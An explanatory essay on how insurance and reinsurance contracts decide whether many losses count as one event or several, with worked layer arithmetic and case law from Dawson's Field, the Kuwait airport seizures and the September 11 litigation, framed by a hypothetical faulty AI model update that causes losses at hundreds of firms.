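# How insurers define one event, and what that means for insuring AI harms

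## How counting losses changes what an insurer pays

Insurance contracts usually set payments per event. For each event, a policy may pay up to $10m and leave the customer to cover the first $100,000 of losses. When one failure harms many people or firms, the amount the insurer owes depends on how many events the losses count as. Insurers and their customers have disputed that number after terrorist attacks, a pandemic and cyberattacks, sometimes with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. AI gives them a new reason to argue, because one fault in a system can harm many firms that rely on it.

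### The basic terms

An insurer charges a fee, called the premium, and promises to pay for certain losses, though rarely in full. The buyer bears the first part of a loss, called the deductible (or, in some contracts, the excess or the retention), and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Contracts generally set the deductible and the limit per event or per claim, and many add an annual limit on the insurer's total payments, however many events there are.

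An insurer that covers thousands of houses along one coast could fail after a single hurricane, so it pays a reinsurer to take on part of the risk. The insurer that buys this protection is called the reinsured. In one kind of reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and the losses, perhaps 30%. The number of events hardly matters there, because 30% of the total loss is the same however the losses are grouped. William points out in *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* (2021) that grouping matters in such contracts only if the parties add a limit per event.

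How losses are counted matters a great deal under an excess-of-loss treaty, which covers a whole portfolio of policies and pays the part of a loss above one amount and up to another. A law report in The Independent, on a dispute between the insurer Charter Re and the syndicates that reinsured it, sets out a typical clause. The reinsurers owed nothing until Charter Re's net loss "arising out of one event" passed £3m, and then owed the excess up to £2m. Charter Re would therefore have received £1.5m for an event costing it £4.5m, and £2m for one costing it £9m. Insurers call such a slice of cover a layer and often stack several, each starting where the one below stops.

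The payment from a layer follows a short formula. Write X for the reinsured's loss from one event, d for the deductible and L for the limit:

payment = min(L, max(0, X − d))

For each event, the reinsurer pays the loss minus the deductible, up to the limit. It pays nothing if the loss doesn't exceed the deductible. The loss, X, is what the reinsured has paid its policyholders, plus the expense of settling their claims, minus anything it has recovered elsewhere. If several events occur in a year, the parties add the payments together, subject to any annual limit.

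A big event in January can use up the treaty's limit and leave the insurer without that cover for the rest of the year. Many treaties therefore include reinstatements, which renew the limit after a loss has used it up, often for an extra premium. A treaty with a $200m limit and two reinstatements can pay up to $600m over the year, but no more than $200m for any one event.

All of this depends on a rule for deciding which losses belong together. The parties set that rule in an aggregation clause, which treats several linked losses as one when they apply the deductible or the limit. The clause names the unifying factor that the losses must share, such as "one event" or "one originating cause". English courts are reluctant to supply a clause that the parties left out. William cites a 2000 decision in which the Commercial Court, the specialist business court in London, refused to do so because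 the policy worked without one and so many versions were in use that nobody could have said which the parties had silently agreed to.

### Six hundred firms and one treaty

Suppose a failure costs each of 600 firms $1m, and one insurer pays all their claims in full, for a total of $600m. Its reinsurance treaty pays up to $200m above $50m per event, and the limit can be reinstated twice. This example leaves out any extra premium for the reinstatements.

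If the 600 losses are one event, X is $600m. Subtracting the deductible leaves $550m, and the limit reduces that to $200m. The insurer bears the remaining $400m of the $600m.

Now suppose the losses count as three events of 200 firms each. X is $200m for each event, so the treaty pays $150m three times and the insurer collects $450m. The insurer needs the reinstatements to collect the full amount, because the first event uses up three-quarters of the original limit. Its own share of the loss falls to $150m, made up of three $50m deductibles.

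With twelve events of 50 firms each, X is $50m. That equals the deductible, so the treaty pays nothing for any of the events and the insurer bears the full $600m. The firms and their losses are the same in all three versions.

| Number of equal events | Loss per event | Treaty pays per event, limit intact | Total with two reinstatements | Total with no reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
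| 2 | $300m | $200m | $400m | $200m |
| 3 | $200m | $150m | $450m | $200m |
| 4 | $150m | $100m | $400m | $200m |
| 6 | $100m | $50m | $300m | $200m |
| 10 | $60m | $10m | $100m | $100m |
| 12 | $50m | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each additional event gives the reinsured another $200m of limit but also costs it another $50m deductible. For n equal events and a total loss S, the reinstated treaty pays the smaller of nL and S − nd, where L is the limit and d is the deductible, or nothing if the deductibles exceed the loss. With few events, the limit caps the payment, and splitting helps the reinsured. From three events onward, the deductibles determine the payment, and further splitting reduces it. Without reinstatement, splitting never helps the reinsured, because the treaty has only one $200m limit for the year.

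Real losses may not divide into equal events. With three events of 500, 50 and 50 firms, the insurer would receive only $200m, so which firms are grouped together can matter as much as the number of groups.

### Who wants the losses grouped

Grouping losses into one event sometimes favors the buyer and sometimes the insurer. Roughly, a buyer wants its losses grouped when each is small compared with the deductible, and counted separately when the total is large compared with the limit. In litigation, each side argues for the count that favors it.

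The Lloyds TSB pensions case shows how a deductible's effect depends on whether losses are grouped. Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure* reports around 22,000 claims from customers over pensions that the banks' salespeople should not have sold them. The law firm CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* puts the total at about £125m, with no single claim above £35,000. The banks' policy had a deductible of £1m for each claim. Grouped into one claim, the losses would have exceeded the deductible by about £124m. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled unanimously that the wording did not allow grouping, which left every claim below the deductible.

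In the UK Supreme Court case *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), investors in two holiday developments, one in Turkey and one in Morocco, alleged that a firm of solicitors had released their money to the developer without adequate security. Their claims came to more than £10m, and the solicitors' policy paid at most £3m per claim. The insurer, AIG, argued that all the claims should count as one, which would limit its payment to £3m. The investors' trustees argued that the claims should not be grouped at all or, failing that, should be grouped by development. On the facts then before it, the court grouped the claims by development, so up to £6m was available.

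Some policyholders have wanted the same claims counted together for one part of a policy and separately for another. Allen & Overy's *701 aggregations* describes the case of Spire, a private hospital company that faced more than 700 claims under a policy that paid up to £10m if they were linked and £20m if they were separate. Spire also owed an excess of £25,000 on each claim. According to the insurer Hiscox, Spire wanted the claims grouped for the excess but not for the limit, so that it would pay £25,000 once and have the full £20m of cover. The Court of Appeal applied the lower limit in 2018, and the law firm Gowling WLG concluded that courts will not strain these clauses to suit either party. In the United States, Carlton Fields' *Defining logical connection* describes policyholders who call lawsuits "related" when that reduces the retentions they owe but deny it when it would reduce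 the limits available to them.

Counting losses also changes what reinsurers pay, and the sums are larger. The Commercial Court's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (2026) concerned 174 losses that an insurer had paid on conferences and other gatherings cancelled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reinsurance treaties had a $1m deductible. The insurer sorted the losses into seven groups, one for each jurisdiction whose authorities had restricted gatherings, and claimed about $177m. Its reinsurers applied the deductible to each of the 174 losses, only 40 of which exceeded it, and put the claim at $37.5m.

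Even reinsurers of the same company can want losses counted differently. In the 600-firm example, a second layer might pay up to $200m above $250m per event. That upper layer would pay its full $200m if there is one event, but nothing if there are three, because none of them would be large enough to reach it. The reinsurer of the lower layer would pay $200m for one event and $450m for three. The upper reinsurer should therefore argue for three events and the lower one for a single event.

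This is why English courts read aggregation clauses without favouring a wide or a narrow meaning. Under a familiar rule, courts should resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the contract, which in insurance is often the insurer. *Aggregation of insurance claims*, by barristers at Devereux Chambers, explains that the rule seldom fits aggregation clauses because they may help either side. Lord Hobhouse made the same point in the Lloyds TSB case, where he wanted such clauses "construed in a balanced fashion giving effect to the words used". In *Woodman*, Lord Toulson, speaking for the Supreme Court, gave the same reason and added one specific to solicitors' insurance. The Law Society, as the solicitors' regulator, had set the minimum terms and had to weigh protection of the public against the cost of cover.

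I think the only workable approach is to give the same words one meaning for both the deductible and the limit. A court that always favoured the policyholder would have to read them widely when it applied the deductible and narrowly when it applied the limit, which is more or less what Spire asked for. The parties can agree on separate grouping rules for each, but they have to write them down.

The parties also may not know which rule favours them until the claims arrive, a point William quotes from the judge Lord Mustill. But they can choose the deductible and limit together with the wording. A wide clause makes it easier for losses to exceed both the deductible and the limit, so a buyer and seller who agree on such a clause may want to raise both.

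### One set of losses, several counts

The same losses pass through at least two contracts, the firm's insurance policy and the insurer's reinsurance treaty. Each has its own deductible and limit, and often its own aggregation clause. A firm whose systems fail twice in a week may argue with its insurer over whether it owes one deductible or two. The insurer may then argue with its reinsurer over whether that firm's claim should be combined with 599 others. The outcome of the first dispute affects the second because it changes what the insurer has paid, but it does not settle whether the claims should be combined under the treaty.

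The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996). Three underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors back insurance policies, had written business negligently, and the investors sued the agents who had looked after their interests. The agents were insured against such claims, and their insurer had an excess-of-loss reinsurance treaty. The insurance policy grouped losses by "originating cause", while the treaty grouped them by "event", which is a narrower idea. The lower courts had treated the two clauses as having the same effect, but the House of Lords held that there is no presumption of this in excess-of-loss reinsurance.

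William applies invented losses to the case to show how this can affect an insurer. Suppose each of the three underwriters writes ten bad policies, and each policy loses £100,000, for a total of £3m. The insurance policy covering these losses has a deductible of £200,000 and a limit of £1m per originating cause. Each underwriter's approach counts as one cause, so the insurer pays £800,000 for each of the three, or £2.4m. The insurer's reinsurance treaty has a £500,000 deductible per event. An earlier Court of Appeal decision had treated each negligent piece of underwriting as a separate event. That makes thirty events here, all well below the deductible, so the insurer recovers none of the £2.4m it paid.

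If the treaty had also grouped losses by cause, the insurer would have recovered £900,000, less than the £1.5m William suggests. He subtracts the treaty's deductible from the full £1m of loss per underwriter, but the insurer paid only £800,000 per underwriter. Under the layer formula, it would therefore collect £300,000 three times.

Lord Mustill's remedy was to use the same clause in both contracts, but courts may still apply different tests to identical words if New York law governs the policy and English law governs the treaty. William therefore recommends an express term tying the treaty's grouping of losses to the policy's. A reinsurer's promise to follow the insurer's settlements does not generally tie them together, because the insurer's grouping of losses under the policy is no basis for grouping them under the treaty.

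### Why many small losses are the hard case

A fire that does $600m of damage to one factory leaves little doubt about the number of events. Six hundred losses of $1m could in principle count as anything from one event to six hundred, and depending on the count, the reinsured would recover between nothing and $450m under the treaty above.

Manufacturers have long faced this problem. A firm that sells many units of a product may receive many claims, each too small to reach the deductible. William describes a form of cover for this, in which the insurer adds up all the losses in the period, related or not, and pays once the total passes an agreed figure. The insurer then doesn't need to count events under the policy, but still has to count them under a reinsurance treaty that pays by the event, unless the treaty contains a matching extension.

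AI failures could look much like a defective product, but with less agreement about where the defect lies. For example, the provider of an AI model might release a faulty update after 600 businesses have built the model into their own services. One business might misprice loans for a month before anybody notices, while another gives customers wrong refunds for an afternoon. Their insurer could argue that a single update caused all the losses, so they are one event. Its reinsurer could argue that they are hundreds of events, because different companies made separate mistakes on different days. Under the treaty in the example, the reinsurer would owe the insurer $200m if the losses count as one event and nothing if they count separately.

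## What makes several losses one event

In that dispute, the insurer and its reinsurer would disagree about what "event" means. English courts start from *Axa v Field*, where Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place ...". They read "occurrence" as a near synonym unless the rest of the contract shows the parties meant something different.

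In the decisions that William collects, judges accepted the invasion of a country, the faulty fitting of a window and a speed restriction on a railway as events. They rejected a plan, a state of ignorance, poor training of sales staff, and the failure to set up a proper system for protecting stored goods. Most of these don't fit the description because they last for a long time or consist of something not happening, so nobody can say when and where they took place. They may still qualify as an originating cause, which is a wider unifying factor.

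Judges seem to disagree about whether an omission can be an event. Lord Justice Rix wrote that a negligent omission could not be one. But in *Forney v Dominion Insurance* (1969), where a solicitor had missed the deadline for suing a dead man's estate on behalf of two clients, the judge found a single occurrence because one writ would have served for both. The commentators Ken Louw and Deborah Tompkinson suggest reconciling these views by treating an omission as an event if it does harm by itself, as the missed deadline did, but not if somebody has to act before any harm follows. For instance, an underwriter who fails to research a risk harms nobody until he signs a policy.

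### The requirements in *Caudle v Sharp*

*Caudle v Sharp* (1995) concerned an underwriter who had taken on risks without investigating them. The Court of Appeal held that his "blind spot" was not an event, even though it explained all the losses, and that each policy he negligently wrote was a separate event.

Lord Justice Evans said that a reinsured must show a common factor that can properly be called an event, that caused each of the losses and so came before them, and that is not too remote from them. He accepted that the Second World War, the Hundred Years War and the Ice Age were events in ordinary speech, but he didn't believe that the parties to a reinsurance contract had such events in mind. The Court of Appeal used the same requirements in *Scott v Copenhagen Re* (2003), the leading case on how strong the causal link has to be.

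### Dawson's Field and the unities test

Courts often use the unities test to decide whether several losses count as one event. They look at how far the losses share a cause, a place, a time and the intentions of the people responsible. The test comes from *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances* (1972), in which the barrister Michael Kerr gave his reasons as sole arbitrator in a dispute over hijacked aircraft.

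On 6 September 1970, members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked three airliners. They forced two to land at Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan, and took the third, a Pan Am jumbo jet, to Cairo, where they blew it up soon after landing. Three days later they seized a British aircraft and took it to Dawson's Field too. They held the passengers there hostage while demanding the release of prisoners, and on 12 September, after negotiations stalled, they blew up the three aircraft on the airstrip. Insurers that had covered more than one of the aircraft wanted to combine their losses under reinsurance treaties that grouped losses "arising out of one event".

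The reinsurers replied that the insurers' losses dated from the hijackings. Had Kerr agreed, he would have refused to group any of them, because different people had seized the aircraft in widely separated places. But the aircraft at Dawson's Field had stood undamaged for days, and he inferred that the hijackers would probably have released them if the governments had quickly given in. He therefore dated the losses from the explosions. This was a large part of his reason for grouping them, since the explosions, unlike the hijackings, happened side by side, within minutes and on a single decision.

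The three aircraft weren't destroyed at exactly the same time. The charges in the Swissair aircraft went off late, and the hijackers may have had to set them off with gunfire. Kerr thought that all three were beyond repair in less than ten minutes and that the small delay made no difference. He liked an example from the reinsurers' own side, a mass execution by firing squad, and could not see how anyone would say that the victims had died in a series of occurrences.

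The jumbo jet destroyed at Cairo was not grouped with the aircraft blown up in Jordan, and the insurers did not argue that it should be. The hijackers' overall plan connected the two places, but Kerr held that a plan cannot by itself be an event. Carrying out a decision can be an event, however, and he saw no reason to treat the explosions in Jordan as more than one, because the hijackers had decided to blow up the three aircraft together and had then done it.

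Kerr gave his reasons on the understanding that nobody would refer to them in later proceedings without his consent, but English courts have relied on them since at least 1996.

### Whose view of the facts counts

Kerr thought the number of occurrences depended on the observer, and wrote that the answer "must be subjective." If a submarine attacked a convoy, the crews would regard each sinking as a separate occurrence. An admiral at headquarters might regard the whole attack as one, and a historian almost certainly would. To decide his own case, Kerr imagined an informed observer at Dawson's Field on the day of the explosions.

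In *Kuwait Airways v Kuwait Insurance* (1996), Rix, then a Commercial Court judge, placed the informed observer "in the position of the insured". The observer knows the true facts as they stood at the time, even if nobody then knew them all, and a court may use later events to work out what those facts were.

In reinsurance, this leaves some doubt about who "the insured" is. It could be the firm that bought the original policy or the insurer that bought the reinsurance. William understands Rix to mean the firm. The point arose in *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors* (2013), a dispute over reinsurance for the September 11 attacks that Field decided. The reinsurer complained that the arbitrators had imagined an independent bystander when they should have imagined one in the position of the insured under the reinsurance contracts. Field was satisfied that they had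 the right viewpoint in mind, partly because they had described those contracts in detail. That suggests "the insured" is the insurer that bought the reinsurance, contrary to William's reading.

Field noted that the reinsurer's counsel had not tried to show that the viewpoint changed the result. In other cases it might. If a shopkeeper's windows are smashed in a riot, the shopkeeper may see the damage to the shop as the event, while an insurer with policies on shops across the city may see the whole riot as the event.

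### The aircraft at Kuwait airport

Iraq invaded Kuwait early on 2 August 1990, and by mid-morning its forces controlled the airport, where fifteen Kuwait Airways aircraft were parked. The Iraqis flew fourteen of them to Iraq by 8 August. The last was not airworthy at first and left later in August or in September. The airline's war-risks policy grouped losses by "occurrence", so Rix had to decide how many occurrences there had been.

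Rix found that there was one occurrence. The airline had lost all fifteen aircraft on 2 August, when the Iraqis captured them intending to keep them, and it did not matter that the flights to Iraq came later. The aircraft were in one place, the same peril had affected them all, and the Iraqis had the same purpose for each. Rix also thought it fair to describe an occurrence broadly when the policy insured against war. He called this one the successful invasion of Kuwait, including the capture of the airport and the aircraft, though there would still have been one occurrence if he had called it the capture of the fleet.

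As at Dawson's Field, much depended on when the owner lost the aircraft. Hijackers who want a ransom may return an aircraft, so the owner has not yet lost it when they take it, whereas an army that means to keep an aircraft deprives the owner of it as soon as it seizes it.

Iraqi troops also seized a sixteenth aircraft at the airport, a British Airways Boeing 747 that had been delayed there on its way to Madras. It never left, and accounts of its loss differ. Mondaq's *Back to the Future* attributes its destruction to coalition fire during the war of early 1991, whereas Liability Risk and Insurance's *Single or aggregating event* calls the loss a retaliatory response to the outbreak of that war.

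The British Airways aircraft was the main difficulty in *Scott v Copenhagen Re*, a test case for the reinsurance market on the words "arising from any one event". According to CMS's *Aggregation of losses arising out of the invasion of Kuwait*, the reinsured wanted to combine all the losses, including Kuwait Airways' spare parts, as arising from the capture of the airport. The reinsurer said that each aircraft was a separate event, and that the British Airways loss came from the outbreak of war in January 1991.

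Mr Justice Langley, who tried the case, agreed with neither of them entirely. He grouped the fifteen Kuwait Airways aircraft with the spares but left out the British Airways aircraft. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Gulf war jet losses more than one event*, he found that the British Airways loss shared only its location with the others and differed in timing, cause and reasons. The Iraqis had taken the Kuwaiti fleet for economic gain. Accounts of how the British Airways aircraft was destroyed on the ground six months later differ, but in none of them was economic gain the motive. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision in May 2003, and LawFuel reports that this dated the British Airways loss to between 13 and 26 February 1991.

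### Why the causal link must be significant

On appeal in *Scott*, the reinsured argued that a fairly weak causal link was enough. On that test, it would have had a good case. The British Airways aircraft would have flown on to Madras without the invasion, so in a loose sense the invasion caused the loss of that aircraft too.

Rix, by now in the Court of Appeal, rejected the argument because it had no stopping point. If a weak link were enough, a party that wanted to group more losses together could trace them past the invasion to its causes, and then to "the causes of causes". An aggregation clause that grouped all losses with a shared history would no longer distinguish one event from several. Rix therefore required a significant link, and told courts to prefer a nearer and more relevant cause to a distant one.

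The link doesn't have to be as close as proximate cause, though, which is the dominant, effective cause that insurance lawyers look for when they decide whether a policy covers a loss at all. Suppose an earthquake breaks gas pipes across a city and fires start in forty buildings. The proximate cause of each loss may be the fire in that building. Grouping losses only by proximate cause could therefore produce forty events, even though most people would say that the losses arose out of the earthquake. Kerr had already suggested that "arising out of" was probably wider than proximate cause, because these clauses assume that one event can cause several losses. In *Caudle*, the contract distinguished between an occurrence and the event it arose out of, so if the occurrence was the proximate cause of the loss, the event had to be earlier in the chain of causes.

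A "significant" cause can be more remote than the proximate cause, but the word does little to limit how remote. In the 2026 dispute over cancelled conferences, both sides told the Commercial Court that they accepted the rule in *Scott*, but they disagreed about which government measure, if any, had caused many of the 174 cancellations.

### Are the unities only a label for intuition?

William thinks the English rules give no usable standard. In *Scott*, Rix reduced the question to whether one event should be regarded as the cause of the losses, so that it is appropriate to treat them as one. William objects that this is circular, because a court is supposed to use the strength of the causal link to decide whether grouping is appropriate. Under Rix's test, the court instead decides what is appropriate in order to settle how strong the link must be.

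He thinks the unities don't fill the gap either. Three aircraft blowing up next to each other within minutes shows how close together the losses were, but not how strongly any event caused each of them.

Courts also apply the unities flexibly, and William's best evidence of this concerns time. After a fatal derailment in 2000, the operator of Britain's railway network imposed emergency speed restrictions over 36 months, and train companies claimed for the disruption. The Commercial Court found no unity of time and treated each restriction as a separate event. In another case, a company had installed asbestos insulation for many years and faced more than 318,000 claims. The court let arbitrators treat the company's decision each year to continue as one event, and accepted that this satisfied the unities. It is hard to see why a year of installing asbestos has more unity than a few weeks of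 speed restrictions.

Courts have not settled whether the acts that cause the losses or the losses themselves have to be in the same place. Kerr looked at the acts that destroyed the aircraft, while Rix looked at the losses. The choice made no difference in either case, but it would in William's example of a cyberattack launched from the United Kingdom that damages computers all over China, because the hackers' acts share a location and the losses do not.

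Courts reply that they never offered the unities as a formula. Rix wrote in *Scott* that counting events "remains an exercise of judgment", which the unities can assist by breaking the facts into parts, and a later court called them "merely an aid". This fairly describes what judges do, but in saying it the courts concede William's point about predictability. Arbitration makes the problem worse, because many reinsurance disputes go to arbitrators, and an English court hearing an appeal on a point of law will not replace their judgment with its own. Field upheld the arbitrators' count because it was open to them on the evidence. Two panels could therefore count the same losses differently, and both awards could survive an appeal.

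Even so, the test involves more than intuition. Someone going on instinct might well have grouped the British Airways aircraft with the other fifteen, since the same army had seized it at the same airport on the same day. Langley had to ask when it was destroyed, by what and for what purpose, and the answers separated it from the rest. A losing party can challenge findings like these in a way it can't challenge a hunch. The test works well enough when most of the unities support the same answer, but it is much less useful when they conflict, because nobody has said how much weight each one carries.

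### The American tests

American courts usually count "occurrences", or "accidents" in older policies, and their method depends on the state. Most use a cause test, which counts the causes of the damage rather than the people harmed. In a leading example, *Michigan Chemical Corp v American Home Assurance Co* (1984), a chemical company had shipped a toxic flame retardant to a feed supplier in place of a livestock feed ingredient, and farmers had to destroy large numbers of contaminated animals. A federal appeals court held that each mistaken shipment was one occurrence, however many farmers claimed.

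Under the effect test, which few courts now follow, each injured person's loss counts separately. In *Anchor Casualty Co v McCaleb* (1949), an oil well blew out and covered neighbouring land with oil, sand and mud. A federal appeals court treated the damage to each owner's property as a separate accident.

New York uses an "unfortunate event" test, unless the policy says how to group incidents. The state's highest court explained the test in *Appalachian Insurance Co v General Electric Co* (2007), after more than 400,000 people had brought claims over asbestos in General Electric's turbines. The company wanted to treat its alleged failure to warn them as one occurrence, so that the combined claims would reach its higher layers of insurance. The court instead treated each person's exposure to asbestos as the incident that injured them. It then considered whether the exposures were close in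 time and place, and part of one unbroken chain of causes. They were neither, because people had encountered the turbines at different sites over many years, so each person's exposure was a separate occurrence.

New York's test is similar to the unities test, although New York courts first identify the incident that caused the harm and do not consider the underlying causes of that incident.

The three tests can give three different counts of events for the same losses. Suppose a supplier delivers a contaminated load of heating oil to a landlord, who divides it between two buildings on opposite sides of a city. The boiler in one building explodes on Monday and damages three neighbouring shops. The other explodes on Friday and damages two more. Each shop loses $200,000, and the supplier's liability policy has a deductible of $300,000 per occurrence and a limit high enough to cover all the losses.

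| Test | What the court counts | Occurrences | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The contaminated delivery | 1 | $700,000 |
| Unfortunate event | The explosions | 2 | $400,000 |
| Effect | The damaged shops | 5 | $0 |

The cause test gives a count of one only if the court treats the delivery as the cause. A court that preferred the immediate cause would count the two explosions instead. An English court applying the word "event" would face much the same choice. The delivery could qualify as an event because it happened at a particular time and place, before all the damage. The supplier would still have to persuade the court that the link between the delivery and each damaged shop was significant, even though the landlord had divided the oil and the explosions were four days apart.

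## The September 11 attacks: one event or two

The first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, 2001, and the second at 9:03. Whether insurers counted one event or two depended on the wording of each contract, whose viewpoint the court or arbitrators took, and the kind of loss. In New York, a single lawsuit over the buildings produced both answers. In London, one arbitration panel found two events for the airlines' liabilities, while another grouped thousands of injury claims from the clean-up under one event.

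### Cover still under negotiation

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey owned the World Trade Center site. Silverstein Properties, a developer, took a 99-year lease in the summer of 2001 that required it to insure the buildings. Silverstein's broker, Willis, arranged some $3.5bn of property cover per occurrence, in twelve layers shared among about two dozen insurers. Silverstein bore a deductible of $1m per occurrence. *September 11 Insurance Litigation* (Jennings, 2002), a report for the United States Congress, lists each insurer's share, the largest of which was Swiss Re's, at $778m.

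Everyone agreed the destruction had cost far more than $3.5bn. The insurers owed up to $3.5bn if the attacks were one occurrence and up to about $7bn if they were two. A Swiss Re company sued in October 2001 for a ruling that Silverstein had suffered one insurance loss, and Silverstein counterclaimed for more than one.

On September 11, almost none of the insurers had issued the policy that a court would normally start with. They had issued binders, which are temporary contracts that provide cover while the parties settle the full wording. Allianz had issued a final policy before the attacks, and Travelers, which Silverstein regarded as the lead insurer, issued its policy three days after them. The courts therefore had to work out what each binder meant by "occurrence".

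Silverstein argued that insurers in the higher layers customarily follow the lead insurer's wording, which here was Travelers' standard form. That form left "occurrence" undefined, so Silverstein could argue that the attacks were two occurrences. A federal appeals court rejected the argument about custom for three of the insurers, Hartford, Royal and St. Paul. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, Chief Judge Walker (2003) explained that a binder and the policy that replaces it are separate contracts. An insurer might well have agreed to adopt the lead insurer's policy later, but that wouldn't show which terms it had agreed to in the meantime. The best evidence of those terms was any draft the parties had exchanged before they made the binder, and all three insurers had received Willis's own draft, the WilProp form.

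The evidence was stronger for some insurers than for others. Hartford's underwriter had marked up the WilProp form and offered cover on those terms. Royal's underwriter wrote a note in July predicting that the final policy would probably be a modified Travelers form, but he bound cover on the terms he had already authorised, which came from WilProp. St. Paul's underwriter hadn't reviewed the WilProp form, and had bound $30m of cover by sending the broker a policy number. But she had seen no other form and had no reason to expect one.

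### Why the WilProp wording produced one occurrence

Under WilProp, losses counted as one occurrence if they were attributable, directly or indirectly, to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", regardless of the period or area over which they happened. Walker thought that any reasonable jury would have to find at least a series of similar causes, because two hijacked aircraft had hit the buildings within minutes of each other under a single coordinated plan. He therefore upheld the trial judge's ruling, made without a trial, that there had been one occurrence.

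This definition removed most of the difficulty, because the losses counted as one occurrence whether the cause was taken to be the plot or the two crashes. If the crashes were the causes, there were two, but they were plainly similar and formed a series.

Silverstein's own broker had written the clause to save the buyer deductibles. Counting the attacks as one occurrence saved Silverstein $1m but could cost it up to $3.5bn. Before the attacks, however, a buyer had much more reason to expect several modest losses than two that would each exhaust the whole programme. Two Bermuda insurers, ACE and XL, had already settled in February 2002 by paying $298m and $67m, their full cover for one occurrence. Jennings notes that their contracts reportedly contained a definition like WilProp's.

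### Why an undefined word went to a jury

Travelers had insisted on its own form as a condition of joining the first layer. After Travelers bound cover, Willis sent it a list of more than 76 differences between that form and WilProp. The list didn't mention that one form defined "occurrence" and the other did not, which suggests that nobody at Willis thought the difference important.

Silverstein asked the court to rule against Travelers without a trial. It argued that "occurrence" had a settled meaning in New York law, the direct physical cause of the loss, so the two impacts were two occurrences. It relied mainly on *Arthur A. Johnson Corp v Indemnity Insurance Co* (1959), an early source of New York's "unfortunate event" test. In that case, two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart and let water into two buildings. The state's highest court found two accidents,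 although the same heavy rain had brought down both walls.

Walker answered that *Johnson* concerned liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder has harmed somebody else. The contractors were liable for building bad walls, not for the weather, so the court had no reason to look beyond the walls for a cause. Property insurance covers a policyholder's own losses from outside dangers such as fire or deliberate attack, and a jury might reasonably treat the attack itself as the thing insured against. Walker also knew of no New York decision that counted occurrences by their direct physical cause.

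The closest precedent was a property case, *Newmont Mines Ltd v Hanover Insurance Co* (1986), in which heavy snow had brought down two parts of a roof several days apart. The jury had found two occurrences, and the appeals court let the finding stand. Walker thought a jury could likewise find two occurrences on September 11, or a single, continuous, planned event. The jury would have to decide what Silverstein and Travelers had meant by "occurrence", and not all the evidence favoured Silverstein. A policy-form specialist at Willis had testified that she did not think the WilProp definition departed from the word's usual meaning.

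### Two verdicts and a settlement

The remaining disputes went to trial in 2004, in two phases. Mondaq's *9/11* (2006) reports that the jury in the first phase had to decide which of twelve insurers and twenty Lloyd's syndicates had agreed to the WilProp form. It found that nine of the insurers and all the syndicates had. The other three were among the nine insurers in the second phase, where the jury had to decide how many occurrences there had been under the contracts that did not use WilProp. It found two under every one of those insurers' contracts.

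Both sides appealed. Five of the insurers that had lost in the second phase had wording that grouped losses arising out of one "event", and they argued that the attack was obviously one event. In 2006 Walker replied that "event" could mean all related phenomena, making the attack one event, or a single physical phenomenon such as an aircraft collision, making it two. Both readings were reasonable, so the insurers were not entitled to win as a matter of law. The court upheld the jury's finding without deciding for itself how many events there were.

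In the second phase, evidence of the insurers' usual practice hurt their case. Silverstein's expert testified that insurers normally tie an occurrence to each physical cause of loss, because separate occurrences mean more deductibles for the policyholder to pay. When they want to group the losses from a storm or flood, he said, they use an hours clause, which combines losses within a fixed period. The broker's form grouped losses broadly to save deductibles, while the insurers' forms grouped them narrowly to collect more of them. In a catastrophe, each wording favoured the other side. The appeals court, quoted in Claims Journal, said the forms "were designed with different interests in mind" and so gave different results.

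Business Insurance (2007) reports that insurers with $2.41bn of the cover owed one limit and insurers with $1.13bn owed up to two, so Silverstein could collect at most about $4.68bn. In May 2007 seven insurers agreed to pay $2bn to end all the outstanding cases, which brought the total recovery to about $4.6bn. That was roughly $1.1bn more than one limit across the whole programme and about $2.5bn less than two.

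According to JURIST's *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached* (2007), Silverstein also dropped a claim for $500m in interest on late payments, and the insurers dropped their argument that they could wait to pay until the site had been rebuilt in 2012. The state governor's announcement, reprinted in ProgramBusiness' *State Acheives $2 Billion Settlement of Outstanding World Trade Center Insurance Claims*, puts the two sides' legal and court costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

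Swiss Re owed one limit and Allianz owed two, even though a broker had placed all the cover in one programme within a few weeks. This allows an unusually direct comparison of policy wordings, because the buildings, the policyholder and the attacks were the same for every insurer.

### Why arbitrators in London found two events

Reinsurers in London had argued over the same question for years in confidential arbitrations. CMS describes *Aioi v Heraldglen* (2013) as the first time the English High Court dealt with it. Aioi had sold reinsurance to two other reinsurers, Heraldglen and Advent, whose losses came from claims against American Airlines, United Airlines and the two companies that screened passengers for the flights. The four treaties had limits of $1m to $3m per event and a deductible of only $100,000, so Heraldglen and Advent argued that the attacks were two events, while Aioi argued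 for one.

The treaties grouped losses "arising out of one event", and three arbitrators applied the unities test. On cause, they found that two successful hijackings of two aircraft had caused separate losses. They did not think any other event was a significant enough cause to override this finding.

On place, they accepted that the towers stood close together in a single complex. But the towers were separate buildings, and only one would have been destroyed if only one hijacking had succeeded. Jennings reports that insurers in the New York litigation had planned to prove nearly the opposite, that one crash would have brought down the second tower too or left it uninhabitable. If a single impact could have ruined the whole complex, the losses look much more like they happened in one place.

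The arbitrators measured time from passenger check-in to the collapse of each tower. The hijacking of Flight 11 began at about 8:14, and people on board began to suffer injuries soon afterwards. The North Tower fell at 10:28, 134 minutes after the hijacking began. For Flight 175 and the South Tower, the same period was 72 to 76 minutes. Field, the judge who heard Aioi's appeal, thought the long period was justified because the claims were against airlines and security companies over the hijackings. For the owner of a tower, the loss began when an aircraft hit it. A panel dealing only with damage to the buildings would have had good reason to measure from the first impact at 8:46, and might then have seen two blows to one complex, seventeen minutes apart.

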